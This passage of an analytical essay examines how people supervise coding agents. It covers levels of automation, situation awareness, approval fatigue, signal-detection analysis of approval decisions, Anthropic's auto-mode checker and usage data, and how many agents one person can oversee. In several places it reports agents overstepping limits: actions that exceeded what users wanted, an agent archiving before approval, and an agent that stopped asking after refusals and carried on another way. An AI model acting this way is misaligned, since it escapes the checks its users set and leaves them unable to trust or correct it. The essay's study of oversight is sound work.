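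**Designers cannot build an agent from a level number alone.** Level 5 requires the agent to wait for approval, but the designer still has to decide what the request shows, who receives it, what happens if nobody answers, and whether one approval covers 1,500 accounts or each account needs its own. The Defense Science Board wanted designers to work out which decisions and responsibilities belong to the person and which to the computer, and to let the division change between phases of a mission. This is more useful to a designer than a level number, but it takes much more work.

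The premises show that a level of automation is an incomplete description, but it is still informative because it matters whether the developer could have stopped the deletion.

### Kaber's defence

David Kaber, an engineer who has helped develop and test scales of automation, has defended their use while accepting some of the criticism. His review of the assumptions behind them opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises the special issue.

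Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that levels are much use for prediction or design, but in a published reply to Kaber they agree with much of what he says about the evidence. Kaber accepts that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and in effect he proposes to improve these models rather than discard them. He wants researchers to move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face, and he would allow for other influences on how people and automation work together. Neither side, then, would rely much on an experiment like the one with thirty people.

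The idea of levels has led to at least one piece of design advice. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley argue for intermediate levels because people who only monitor a system lose touch with what it is doing. For the inactive accounts, this would favour having the developer choose the criterion and the agent run the query, rather than having the agent do everything while the developer watches. The advice only partly answers the third premise, because an intermediate level could involve the developer in many different ways.

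### Letting the supervisor set the level

*Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) proposed delegation interfaces, which let the supervisor set the level of automation for each task while the system is in use. The interfaces are modeled on a sports team's playbook. A captain can call a play by name and leave the details to players who know it, or change particular parts. Similarly, a supervisor can give the machine a goal and leave the method open, or specify individual steps and restrictions.

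For the inactive accounts, the developer might define inactive as no login for a year, let the agent choose the batch size, require approval before archiving and forbid deletion. No single level describes all of this arrangement, so the developer does not need to choose one. Permission rules in coding agents can set up a simple version by letting the agent read files freely, making it ask before running a command and blocking some commands altogether.

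Researchers also distinguish systems by who can change the level of automation. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* calls this invocation authority and describes giving it to the person, to the computer, or to both, with one suggesting a change and the other approving it. Delegation interfaces give it to the person. Adaptive automation changes the division of work as conditions change, and Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013) trace its history in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*. Adjustable autonomy is a related idea from research on agents.

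Delegation interfaces deal well with the objection that one number is too crude. They help less with hidden dependence, because the supervisor has to know which parts of the task need attention. The developer in the original example did not realise that "inactive" was ambiguous, so would have had no reason to define it. Choosing detailed settings also takes time, which reduces the benefit of delegating a small job.

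### An approver who always approves

Suppose an agent must get approval for every action, and the developer always approves. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the agent never acts without permission. However, the agent takes the same actions as it would at level 7, only more slowly.

The newer scales have a similar problem. The person acts as an approver, which is level 4 in Feng and colleagues' scheme. But Feng and colleagues also give an agent that must consult its user before every action as an example of low autonomy, and Zheng and colleagues' summary of the scheme puts approval before actions at level 1. The same agent could therefore be rated near the top of the scale or at the bottom. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives the lowest autonomy risk to agents that need a person in the loop for every action. Its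 overall rating is more robust, because it scores reversibility separately and puts an agent in the top risk tier if it scores high on any one dimension. An agent that can permanently delete accounts therefore stays in that tier however many approvals it needs.

A little arithmetic separates what the level fixes from what the person contributes. Let p be the share of the agent's proposed actions that are wrong, and r the share of those wrong actions that the person refuses. The share of proposals that are wrong and go ahead is then

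p(1 − r)

If 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and the developer refuses 80% of those (r = 0.8), 10 go ahead. If the developer approves everything, all 50 go ahead, as they would with no approval step. At level 7 and above, r is zero because the person has no veto. At level 5, r can be anything from zero to one, and the level alone does not determine its value.

Feng and colleagues list meaningless rubber-stamping as an open question for agents that need an approver, and note that an agent needing only a simple approval to do something harmful may be about as risky as one that needs none. Kaber and Endsley class both monitoring and accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as being out of the loop. In a design standard, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires that users have an active role through meaningful tasks at every level of automation, which clicking "yes" 1,000 times barely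 provides. The FAA's reason is that users cannot stay aware of a system's state passively.

A developer who approves every action an agent proposes may be careless, or the agent may have been right every time. Evidence of reflexive approval has to come from cases where the developer should have refused. The approval step still has some value when the person always says yes, because it lets them veto an action and records that they had the chance to object, though not whether they read what they approved.

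### Using a level in an evaluation

The level of automation helps an evaluator work out who could have prevented a mistake. If the agent deleted the accounts at level 7, the developer could not have saved them by paying closer attention at that moment, so the evaluator should look at the decision to allow that level and at the agent's own choices. If the deletion happened at level 5, the developer could have refused it, so the evaluator has to find out whether the request contained enough information for a careful person to do so.

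Evaluators can also use the levels to identify when an agent exceeds its authority. If the developer requires approval before archiving, but the agent archives the accounts first and reports afterwards, it has moved from level 5 to level 7 without permission. This is a fault even if the agent archived the right 1,500 accounts.

An evaluator cannot tell from the level alone whether the delegation was appropriate. Level 7 may be sensible for deleting temporary files that the agent can recreate, but reckless for deleting customer records. Because the same agent may need different levels for different actions, the evaluator should record the level for each stage and action, whether the action was reversible, and what the person saw before it happened.

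## Whether a supervisor notices and corrects failures

A developer who has to approve each action can stop a faulty one only if they notice the fault. Someone then has to finish or repair the job. Sheridan called these parts of the supervisor's work monitoring and intervening. Both get harder when the machine usually works, because the supervisor gets little practice at taking over and few reminders that the machine can fail.

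### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants, is the classic account of this problem. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much of the work as they can. The operators keep the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and they must also monitor the automatic system and take over if it fails. Their remaining tasks are rare and difficult, and they no longer do the routine work that used to prepare them.

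Operators also lose skill. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with very few actions, whereas inexperienced operators made the output swing above and below the target. These skills fade without use, so after a long spell of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may be an inexperienced one by the time the automation fails.

Operators also lose their current knowledge of the process. Someone running a plant by hand already knows its recent history and what it is likely to do next, but an operator who has just responded to an alarm has to work this out first, often while the situation gets worse. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time simply to switch from monitoring to controlling.

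Designers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer uses more information than a person can follow, the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until it can no longer compensate. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training.

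The same thing could happen to a developer who has let an agent write every database query for a year. Suppose they interrupt the clean-up after 900 accounts and find that it used the wrong criterion. To repair the damage, they need to know how to identify those accounts, which other tables the archiving changed, and whether restoring an account sends its owner an email, but they have had no recent practice at this kind of work.

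A developer's situation differs from a plant operator's in two ways. A chemical process keeps moving while the operator thinks, but once the agent has stopped, the developer can usually take time to look things up. The second difference is in prior skill. Bainbridge assumed that people had once done the work by hand, but *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about her paper, points out that many current systems had automation from the start. Unlike the operators Bainbridge described, a developer who learned to program with agents may have no earlier skill to fall back on.

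### Situation awareness

Bainbridge's paper argues that people lose touch with an automated process, but testing this requires a measure. In aviation research, Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as a person's grasp of what is happening (perception), what it means (comprehension) and what will happen next (projection). In the example, perception means knowing that the agent has selected 2,400 accounts, comprehension means realising that 1,300 of them belong to people who still log in, and projection means knowing that the next command will delete them. A developer who reads "2,400" on the screen may still lack comprehension and projection.

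In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, the experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blanks the displays and asks about the current state, such as which aircraft is closest or whether two of them will conflict. The operator answers from memory, and the simulation resumes. The experimenter then scores the share of answers that match the simulator's records.

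An evaluator could do the same with a coding agent by pausing the session just before the archiving command and hiding the screen. The developer would have to say which criterion the agent is using, roughly how many accounts it has selected, and whether anyone can undo the next step. The evaluator could then check these answers against the session logs.

A developer who has forgotten the count but knows where to find it may still supervise well, so remembering the state of a system is not quite the same as being aware of it. The Situation Present Assessment Method allows for this by leaving the displays visible and timing the answers. Both methods can change what they measure, because a developer who has been asked about the criterion will probably check it next time. A developer could also answer every question correctly and still approve the deletion, so an evaluator needs to measure decisions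 as well as awareness.

### Taking over after a failure

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. They varied how much control people kept, then had the expert system fail so that people had to decide alone. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of control people had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. The loss was mainly in comprehension. People working with more automation still knew the basic facts but understood less of what they meant for the task.

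Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who only receive a recommendation work through the information less thoroughly than people who have to reach a decision. If this is right, putting more data on the developer's screen may not help much unless the developer works through it. The measured effect was also a delay, which matters more in a cockpit than for a database that doesn't change while the developer thinks.

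Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) compared levels of automation on a simulated telerobot, a robot that a person operates from a distance. They measured performance, situation awareness and workload. More automation improved routine performance, but people coped less well when the automation failed.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment with thirty people in which situation awareness was higher and workload lower when the computer selected the option, so more automation does not always reduce awareness. Performance was worse when people and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. Keeping a person involved can therefore hurt performance if the involvement is badly designed.

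Experiments like these are small and use different tasks. Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 of them in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ordered the conditions by degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over later stages of the work or does more within a stage. A higher degree of automation clearly improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. It also tended to reduce situation awareness and worsen performance when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. Onnasch and colleagues summarised the effects by statistical significance, so their results are better evidence that the trade-off exists than of its size.

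Their boundary does not mean that a developer can safely leave the analysis to an agent, since the agent in the example goes wrong at that stage. Experiments on taking over usually start with a failure that people know about, whereas the agent's query runs normally and returns a plausible number. A developer who is fully capable of fixing the selection might never find out that it needs fixing.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who also doubt the value of levels of automation, later tested the trade-off with licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it. They argue that results from novices doing simplified tasks may not carry over to professionals. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study did not properly test what happens when automation fails. Developers, like plant operators, know their systems well. But operators regularly rehearse emergencies,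 while few developers practise recovering from an agent's mistakes, so it is hard to say whether the results from novices or from operators describe developers better.

Zhu and Cai (2026) warn in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. A direct test would be to stop the agent halfway through a clean-up on a copy of the database and time how long the developer takes to restore the right accounts.

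### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Reliance means acting on a machine's output or letting it proceed, whether or not that is warranted. Over-reliance is relying on the machine when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting or redoing its work when it is right. Earlier researchers called these misuse and disuse. Approving the deletion of 1,300 active customers would be over-reliance, while rewriting a correct query by hand would be under-reliance.

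A supervisor who misses faults may be unable to tell faulty actions from sound ones, or may be reluctant to stop anything. One bad approval is little evidence of which, but over many decisions signal detection theory can separate the two. The theory grew out of work on radar, where operators had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer supervises 200 actions, of which 20 are faulty.

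| | Stopped | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty actions | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Sound actions | 9 | 171 | 180 |

The hit rate H is the share of faulty actions that the developer stops, 8/20 = 0.40. H is the same quantity as r in the earlier formula for an approver. The false-alarm rate F is the share of sound actions that the developer stops, 9/180 = 0.05.

The theory assumes that every action looks suspicious to some degree. Faulty actions look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and in the simplest version both follow normal curves with the same spread. The developer stops any action that looks more suspicious than some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the cut-off lies above the midpoint between them. Both follow from H and F:

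d' = z(H) − z(F) = −0.25 − (−1.64) = 1.39

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] = −½(−0.25 − 1.64) ≈ 0.95

Here z(p) is the value below which a proportion p of a standard normal distribution lies. A d' of zero would mean that the developer was guessing. With a d' of 1.39, a developer who saw one faulty and one sound action side by side would pick out the faulty one about 84% of the time. The positive criterion shows a bias towards letting actions through, which partly explains why this developer misses 12 of the 20 faults despite being able to tell faulty and sound actions apart fairly well.

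Telling the developer to be more careful would mainly lower the criterion. At the same sensitivity, a developer who stopped 16 of the 20 faulty actions would also stop about 52 sound ones instead of 9. A request that shows the selection rule and some sample accounts could increase sensitivity, letting the developer catch more faults without stopping more sound actions.

These figures are imprecise because they come from only 20 faulty actions. A hit rate of 8 in 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 22% to 61%. The calculation also counts every fault equally, although one of the 12 misses might be a badly named file and another the loss of the customer table. Evaluators could plant more faults to get better estimates, but this may make people more alert than usual. In a visual search experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed about 7% of targets when half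 the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

### Why the approval rate is uninformative

The developer in the illustration approved 183 of the 200 actions, or 91.5%. Very different supervisors could have the same approval rate:

| Supervisor (illustration) | Faulty actions stopped, of 20 | Sound actions stopped, of 180 | Approval rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
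| Discriminating | 16 | 1 | 91.5% | 3.38 | 0.85 |
| The developer above | 8 | 9 | 91.5% | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| Almost guessing | 2 | 15 | 91.5% | 0.10 | 1.33 |

The first supervisor lets 4 faulty actions through and the last lets 18 through. If p is the share of actions that are faulty, the approval rate is

A = 1 − [pH + (1 − p)F]

A alone cannot determine the three unknowns. The approval rate can also change while the supervisor's behavior stays the same. If the agent improved until only 2% of its actions were faulty, a developer whose hit and false-alarm rates had not changed would approve about 94% of all actions. Someone who saw only the approval rate might conclude that the developer had become careless.

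Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* cites the 93% approval rate for Claude Code when explaining approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying close attention after many prompts. The fatigue may well be real, but the approval rate cannot establish it, because it does not measure how many faulty requests users stop. If a tenth of the requests were faulty, users could approve 93% of all requests whether they stopped none of the faulty ones or 70% of them.

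Anthropic does report the necessary rates for auto mode, in which an automatic checker replaces the person as approver. The checker let through 17% of 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had exceeded what the user wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It has two stages, and the second re-examines whatever the first flags. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. Adding the second stage raises d' from about 2.9 to 3.6 and c from about −0.1 to 0.85, which means the checker distinguishes overreaching actions from ordinary ones better but also blocks less readily.

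Ranking human supervisors against these figures would be unfair because the 52 actions exclude faults that nobody noticed. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic also says auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

### Experienced users of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code to compare new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.

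Anthropic's interpretation is that users shift with experience from checking each action beforehand, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work, watching it, and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, people grant more autonomy without giving up control. Anthropic adds that experience may also help users judge better when to intervene.

A less reassuring interpretation of the same figures is that experienced users check fewer individual actions and notice problems later. A user who checks every command can refuse a bad one at the prompt, which does not count as an interruption. With auto-approval on, the same user has to interrupt the agent, possibly after the command has run. Interruptions could therefore increase even if users caught fewer mistakes overall.

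This change in method could explain the whole increase. Suppose, for illustration, that people at every level of experience interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in others, and that every session has the same number of turns. If 20% of sessions are auto-approved, the overall rate is 0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1 = 5%. If 40% are, it is 0.4 × 21 + 0.6 × 1 = 9%. The rate rises because users choose auto-approval more often, while their attentiveness within each kind of session stays the same. Anthropic does not publish separate rates for the two kinds of session, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

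There are other explanations too. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users may not yet have changed Claude Code's default setting, which asks for approval. The experienced users may also have differed from typical new users from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Most people do not use a coding agent that heavily, and those who do may have been comfortable with auto-approval from their first week.

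Users also interrupt for different reasons, so an interruption is not always a hit, meaning a failure that the supervisor noticed. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions for the study, and the largest group, 32%, supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

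To choose between the two interpretations, Anthropic would need to compare the share of faulty actions that new and experienced users stopped on similar tasks. The logs record what users did, but they do not include an independent judgement of which actions users should have stopped.

Another result in the study shows how easily people can read such counts either way. Between August and December, Anthropic's staff went from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, according to Claude's classification. Anthropic treats fewer interventions here, but more interruptions among experienced users, as a good sign. Both interpretations may be right, but the counts alone do not establish either.

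Anthropic uses the findings to argue against requiring people to approve every action, because such rules add friction without necessarily improving safety. The approval arithmetic supports the point about safety, since a compulsory prompt does not guarantee that supervisors will catch a high proportion of failures. It does not show that watching and interrupting works better, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that need less attention.

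### How developers say they oversee agents

Interviews can supply some of the reasons that usage records leave out. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers oversaw agents by setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it while it worked, and reviewing the result. They talked most about review and rarely monitored in real time. When they did monitor, they often glanced at the output or relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run.

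This is some evidence against the idea that people who stop approving actions start watching the agent instead. However, these developers usually gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was little to watch. Twelve of them worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and agents have changed a lot since 2025.

The developers found the code hard to review because they had not written it. One spent a long time trying to understand an agent's code just to change something like a font size. Every correction also made more work, because the agent might have changed other things at the same time, so the developer had to review everything again. Correcting an agent during a task was also unreliable, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start over.

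Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used to keep review manageable, each of which could fail in the clean-up:

- **Treating the plan as a record of the work.** The plan may say "archive inactive accounts" while the query selects them by purchases.
- **Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct.** If the agent wrote the tests using the same definition of "inactive", they will pass.
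- **Skimming.** With 1,300 wrong accounts among 2,400, a glance at twenty would almost certainly reveal the problem if the list showed last logins. If only 1% of the accounts were wrong, all twenty would look fine about 82% of the time.
- **Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas.** A developer who does not know the billing system has no independent way to tell whether archiving an account cancels its renewal.

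Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, because reading every line could take more time than the agent saves. The last shortcut is the most worrying, because it makes people rely on the agent most when they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

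Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, looked at permission requests. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests, while others blamed deadlines.

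This is evidence of approval fatigue, but survey respondents said they checked some requests more carefully than others. 76.6% said they did so for requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% for unexpected requests. A developer who approves file reads without checking them but stops to check a deletion is using limited attention sensibly. However, this approach can miss a dangerous action that looks routine, such as "archive 2,400 inactive accounts" after a series of similar clean-ups.

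Salerno and colleagues also suggest that software should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. Someone may click "allow" fifty times because they are tired or in a hurry, and a system that learned to approve such actions automatically would keep approving them even when the person had time to review them. Refusals can also be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

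The survey relies on self-reports, and volunteers may have unusually strong views about permissions. Few people want to describe themselves as careless, so the researchers suspect the survey underestimates the share who have become less careful. The respondents were also more confident than the interviewees. Of the 115 respondents, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did, whereas almost half of the interviewees admitted to partial or no understanding.

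A controlled experiment avoids this problem because the researcher knows in advance which actions are faulty. Salerno and colleagues describe one by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some had an automated model review the actions, and others wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The rules blocked less overreach than either other method, perhaps partly because participants set most of them to "ask", which meant they still had to decide when the agent was about to act. Most of the actions that overreached went ahead with a person's explicit approval.

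## How many agents one person can supervise

Some developers whom Park and colleagues observed started another agent while waiting for the first. How many agents a person can run depends on how long each agent can work without attention and how much attention it then needs. In the early 2000s, robotics researchers combined these two quantities in a formula when they wanted one person to operate several robots.

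### The basic estimate

Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent can work acceptably without human attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person must attend to it before they can leave it alone again. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, which is IT/(NT + IT). Fan-out (FO), the number of agents one person can keep working acceptably at the same time, is the inverse of that share:

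FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a coding agent can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. Fan-out is 12/3 + 1 = 5. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues explain the formula as a scheduling problem in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005). While the first agent works alone for 12 minutes, the person has time for four 3-minute interactions, one with each of four other agents. The formula adds one to count the first agent.

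An evaluator who timed only the typing would overestimate fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing a robot, working out its situation, planning what it should do and turning the plan into instructions. They think working out the situation probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. If each cycle in the illustration also needs 6 minutes of review and reorientation, the interaction takes 9 minutes and fan-out falls to 12/9 + 1 ≈ 2.3. One person could then supervise only two agents, because three would need 27 minutes of attention in every 21-minute cycle.

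Review also tends to take longer when there is more work to check. Suppose the extra 6 minutes are all review, and that review time is proportional to the length of the run. An agent that could work alone for an hour would then need 30 minutes of review and 3 of instruction, giving a fan-out of 60/33 + 1 ≈ 2.8. Even with unlimited neglect time, fan-out could not exceed 3, because every two minutes of the agent's work would require a minute of the developer's review. A more capable agent would therefore hardly increase fan-out unless its work was also quicker to check.

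### What the estimate assumes

The formula assumes that the agents are similar and independent, that their needs are predictable, and that switching between them costs nothing.

For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with the others. Suppose one agent can work alone for 5 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, while another can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs 10. Their average times give a fan-out of about 3.7, but one person cannot properly supervise even these two. During the 10 minutes the person spends on the second agent, the first exceeds its 5-minute limit unless the person interrupts that work to attend to it.

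Unpredictable needs cause a similar problem. Five agents that each need 3 minutes fit into a 15-minute cycle only if they take turns. If all five stop at once, the last one waits 12 minutes. Five agents also take up all 15 minutes, leaving the person no slack. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping to that limit would reduce the estimate of 5 agents to 3.5, and the estimate of 2.3 to 1.6.

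The formula is partly circular because switching between robots takes time. Olsen and Goodrich expect that the more robots a person runs, the longer it takes to choose the next one and remember what it was doing. Interaction time therefore rises with the number of robots, which is the number the formula is supposed to calculate.

### Agents that wait for attention

Suppose the account-clearing agent asks for approval while the developer is reviewing another agent's work. It has to wait in a queue. If the developer finishes that review and still doesn't see the request, the agent waits again, this time because the developer has lost situation awareness. Cummings and Mitchell add both kinds of waiting to the formula:

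FO = NT/(IT + W_queue + W_unnoticed) + 1

With a neglect time of 12 minutes, an interaction time of 9 and an average wait of 3, fan-out falls from 2.3 to 2.

The correction counts an agent's waiting time as time the supervisor spends, although a supervisor who has missed a request may have time to spare. Waiting also depends on how many agents the person is supervising, so a figure measured with four agents may not apply to two. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as an upper limit rather than an exact prediction.

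They tested the correction with 12 people, nine of whom had flying experience. After at least 90 minutes of training, each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy targets. One 30-minute session included seven events that required a change of plan, and the other included 13. Three people used each of four versions of the software. The first showed the schedule as a table and the second as a timeline. The third also warned of busy periods and recommended changes. The fourth armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the person objected within 30 seconds, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

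Unnoticed waiting averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in the queue. It made up 63% of the total delay in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, where the total also included the time a drone waited while the person dealt with it. In the harder session, including the delays lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The 36% drop was for the version that fired automatically, so even a highly automated system lost a good deal of its predicted capacity to human inattention.

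Users of the third version unexpectedly became fixated on resolving the busy periods the computer had forecast, and lost track of the drones. A dashboard that keeps suggesting improvements to a developer's schedule could have the same effect.

These percentages compare one prediction with another. Everyone had four drones, so the experiment could not show the number at which people stopped coping. Users of the third version struggled with four, which the corrected formula reflected and the original did not, but this result comes from only three people. The researchers also counted time as unnoticed waiting whenever a drone needed help and the person was doing nothing else, so some of that time may have been spent thinking.

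Some agents need a person's attention more urgently than others. If one agent asks to delete accounts and another reports that its tests have finished, the developer should look at the deletion request first. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, suggest measuring how often a person attends to the robot that the best strategy would choose, though they accept that the best strategy may be impossible to know.

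### Predicted and observed fan-out

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood gave people more robots than they could use and counted how many were active on average. Eight people raced to find 10 targets in simulated mazes, each with 18 robots. They competed for cash prizes because earlier participants, who received a flat payment, had not tried very hard. One type of robot stopped at any obstacle, another bounced off and kept going, and a third planned a route around the obstacles it could sense.

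Olsen and Wood divide activity time, the time a robot makes progress after a command, by interaction time. This is equivalent to the basic formula if the robot keeps working while the person attends to it. They could not observe interaction time directly, so they calculated it from the other two quantities. If the formula works, the calculated value should be the same for all three types of robot, because they shared an interface. For the simplest robots in the denser maze it was 3.06. Using that value to predict fan-out in the other cases gives:

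| Robot | Share of maze blocked | Predicted fan-out | Observed fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounces off obstacles | 35% | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Plans a route | 35% | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Stops at obstacles | 22% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 22% | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Plans a route | 22% | 7.9 | 9.1 |

The predictions are all within about 13% of the observed values, but this shows only that people gave commands at roughly the same pace whichever robots they had. The average number of active robots has to equal the rate of commands multiplied by the average time each command keeps a robot active, so the calculated interaction time is just the average gap between commands. People are unlikely to keep the same pace with coding agents, whose longer runs leave more to review.

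Predicting fan-out was less successful. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by letting robots run on their own, which gave much higher figures than actual use. In practice, people redirected robots that were heading for a dead end, and set short goals because they did not trust the robots with longer ones.

A higher fan-out does not always mean more work gets done. In another race, the simplest robots had a fan-out of 0.9 at their highest speed and 2.5 at a third of that speed, because slow robots take longer to run into trouble. Similarly, a slower coding agent would let a developer supervise more copies, but together they would not produce any more code.

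### Neglect time and run length

To measure neglect time, a researcher sets a floor for acceptable performance, leaves the robot alone and times how long its performance stays above the floor. A higher floor gives a shorter neglect time, so a fan-out figure is hard to interpret unless the researcher also states the floor. Crandall and colleagues add that performance can keep falling while the person works out what is happening, so the person has to return before performance reaches the floor.

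This is fairly easy for a robot whose performance is measured by its speed towards a target, although Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can approach the target quickly while heading into a dead end. The account-clearing agent can similarly appear to make progress while selecting accounts by purchases instead of logins, and the developer may not notice the mistake until reviewing the selection. An evaluator therefore has to work out afterwards when the agent's performance fell below the floor.

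One way to measure neglect time is to run the agent on copies of the database for which the correct result is known, then find the first serious mistake in each log. Suppose there are 20 runs of an hour each, and 19 are still free of serious mistakes after 10 minutes, 16 after 20 minutes, and 12 after an hour. If at least 90% of runs must be free of serious mistakes, neglect time is between 10 and 20 minutes.

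Run length is how long an agent works before it stops, regardless of the quality of its work. The turn durations that Anthropic records for Claude Code are run lengths. The run length in this illustration is an hour, but that does not show that the agent can be neglected for an hour. With an interaction time of 9 minutes, using run length in the formula would give a fan-out of 7.7, while using a neglect time of 10 minutes gives 2.1.

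Neglect time is a less useful measure for irreversible actions, because a single deletion can ruin a run that was acceptable until then. A person needs to approve such actions beforehand, however recently they last checked on the agent.

### Developers running several coding agents

For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight said three was their usual number. The most anyone had run in ordinary sessions was eight, although one person sent small, isolated jobs to 20 cloud sessions. The participants estimated that they did 45.3% of their coding with several agents and 48.6% with one. Long, Shi and colleagues recruited people experienced in working this way, so these figures do not describe developers in general.

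The interviews suggest that the formula's assumptions often fail. One developer had forgotten what they told an agent by the time they returned to its window. Others found that an agent had been waiting for a reply to a question they had not seen. Agents were not always independent either, and one developer found that reconciling their overlapping changes took longer than doing the jobs in sequence. Most of the group tried to prevent such overlap by giving agents separate parts of the code.

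Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, which plans which jobs can run together, keeps summaries of each session and shows on a dashboard which agents need attention. They tested it with 16 people from the same company, nearly all fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each person had 20 minutes to complete six small coding jobs with ParallelPilot, and 20 minutes for six others with GitHub Copilot alone. Half used ParallelPilot first.

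| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed, of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Jobs completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. ParallelPilot seems to have reduced unnoticed waiting, the largest delay in the drone experiment, without making people feel much better able to correct an agent. Users also received a short introduction to planning and monitoring parallel work, which may explain part of the gain. However, of the eight people who started with ParallelPilot, six said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, which would make the measured difference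 smaller.

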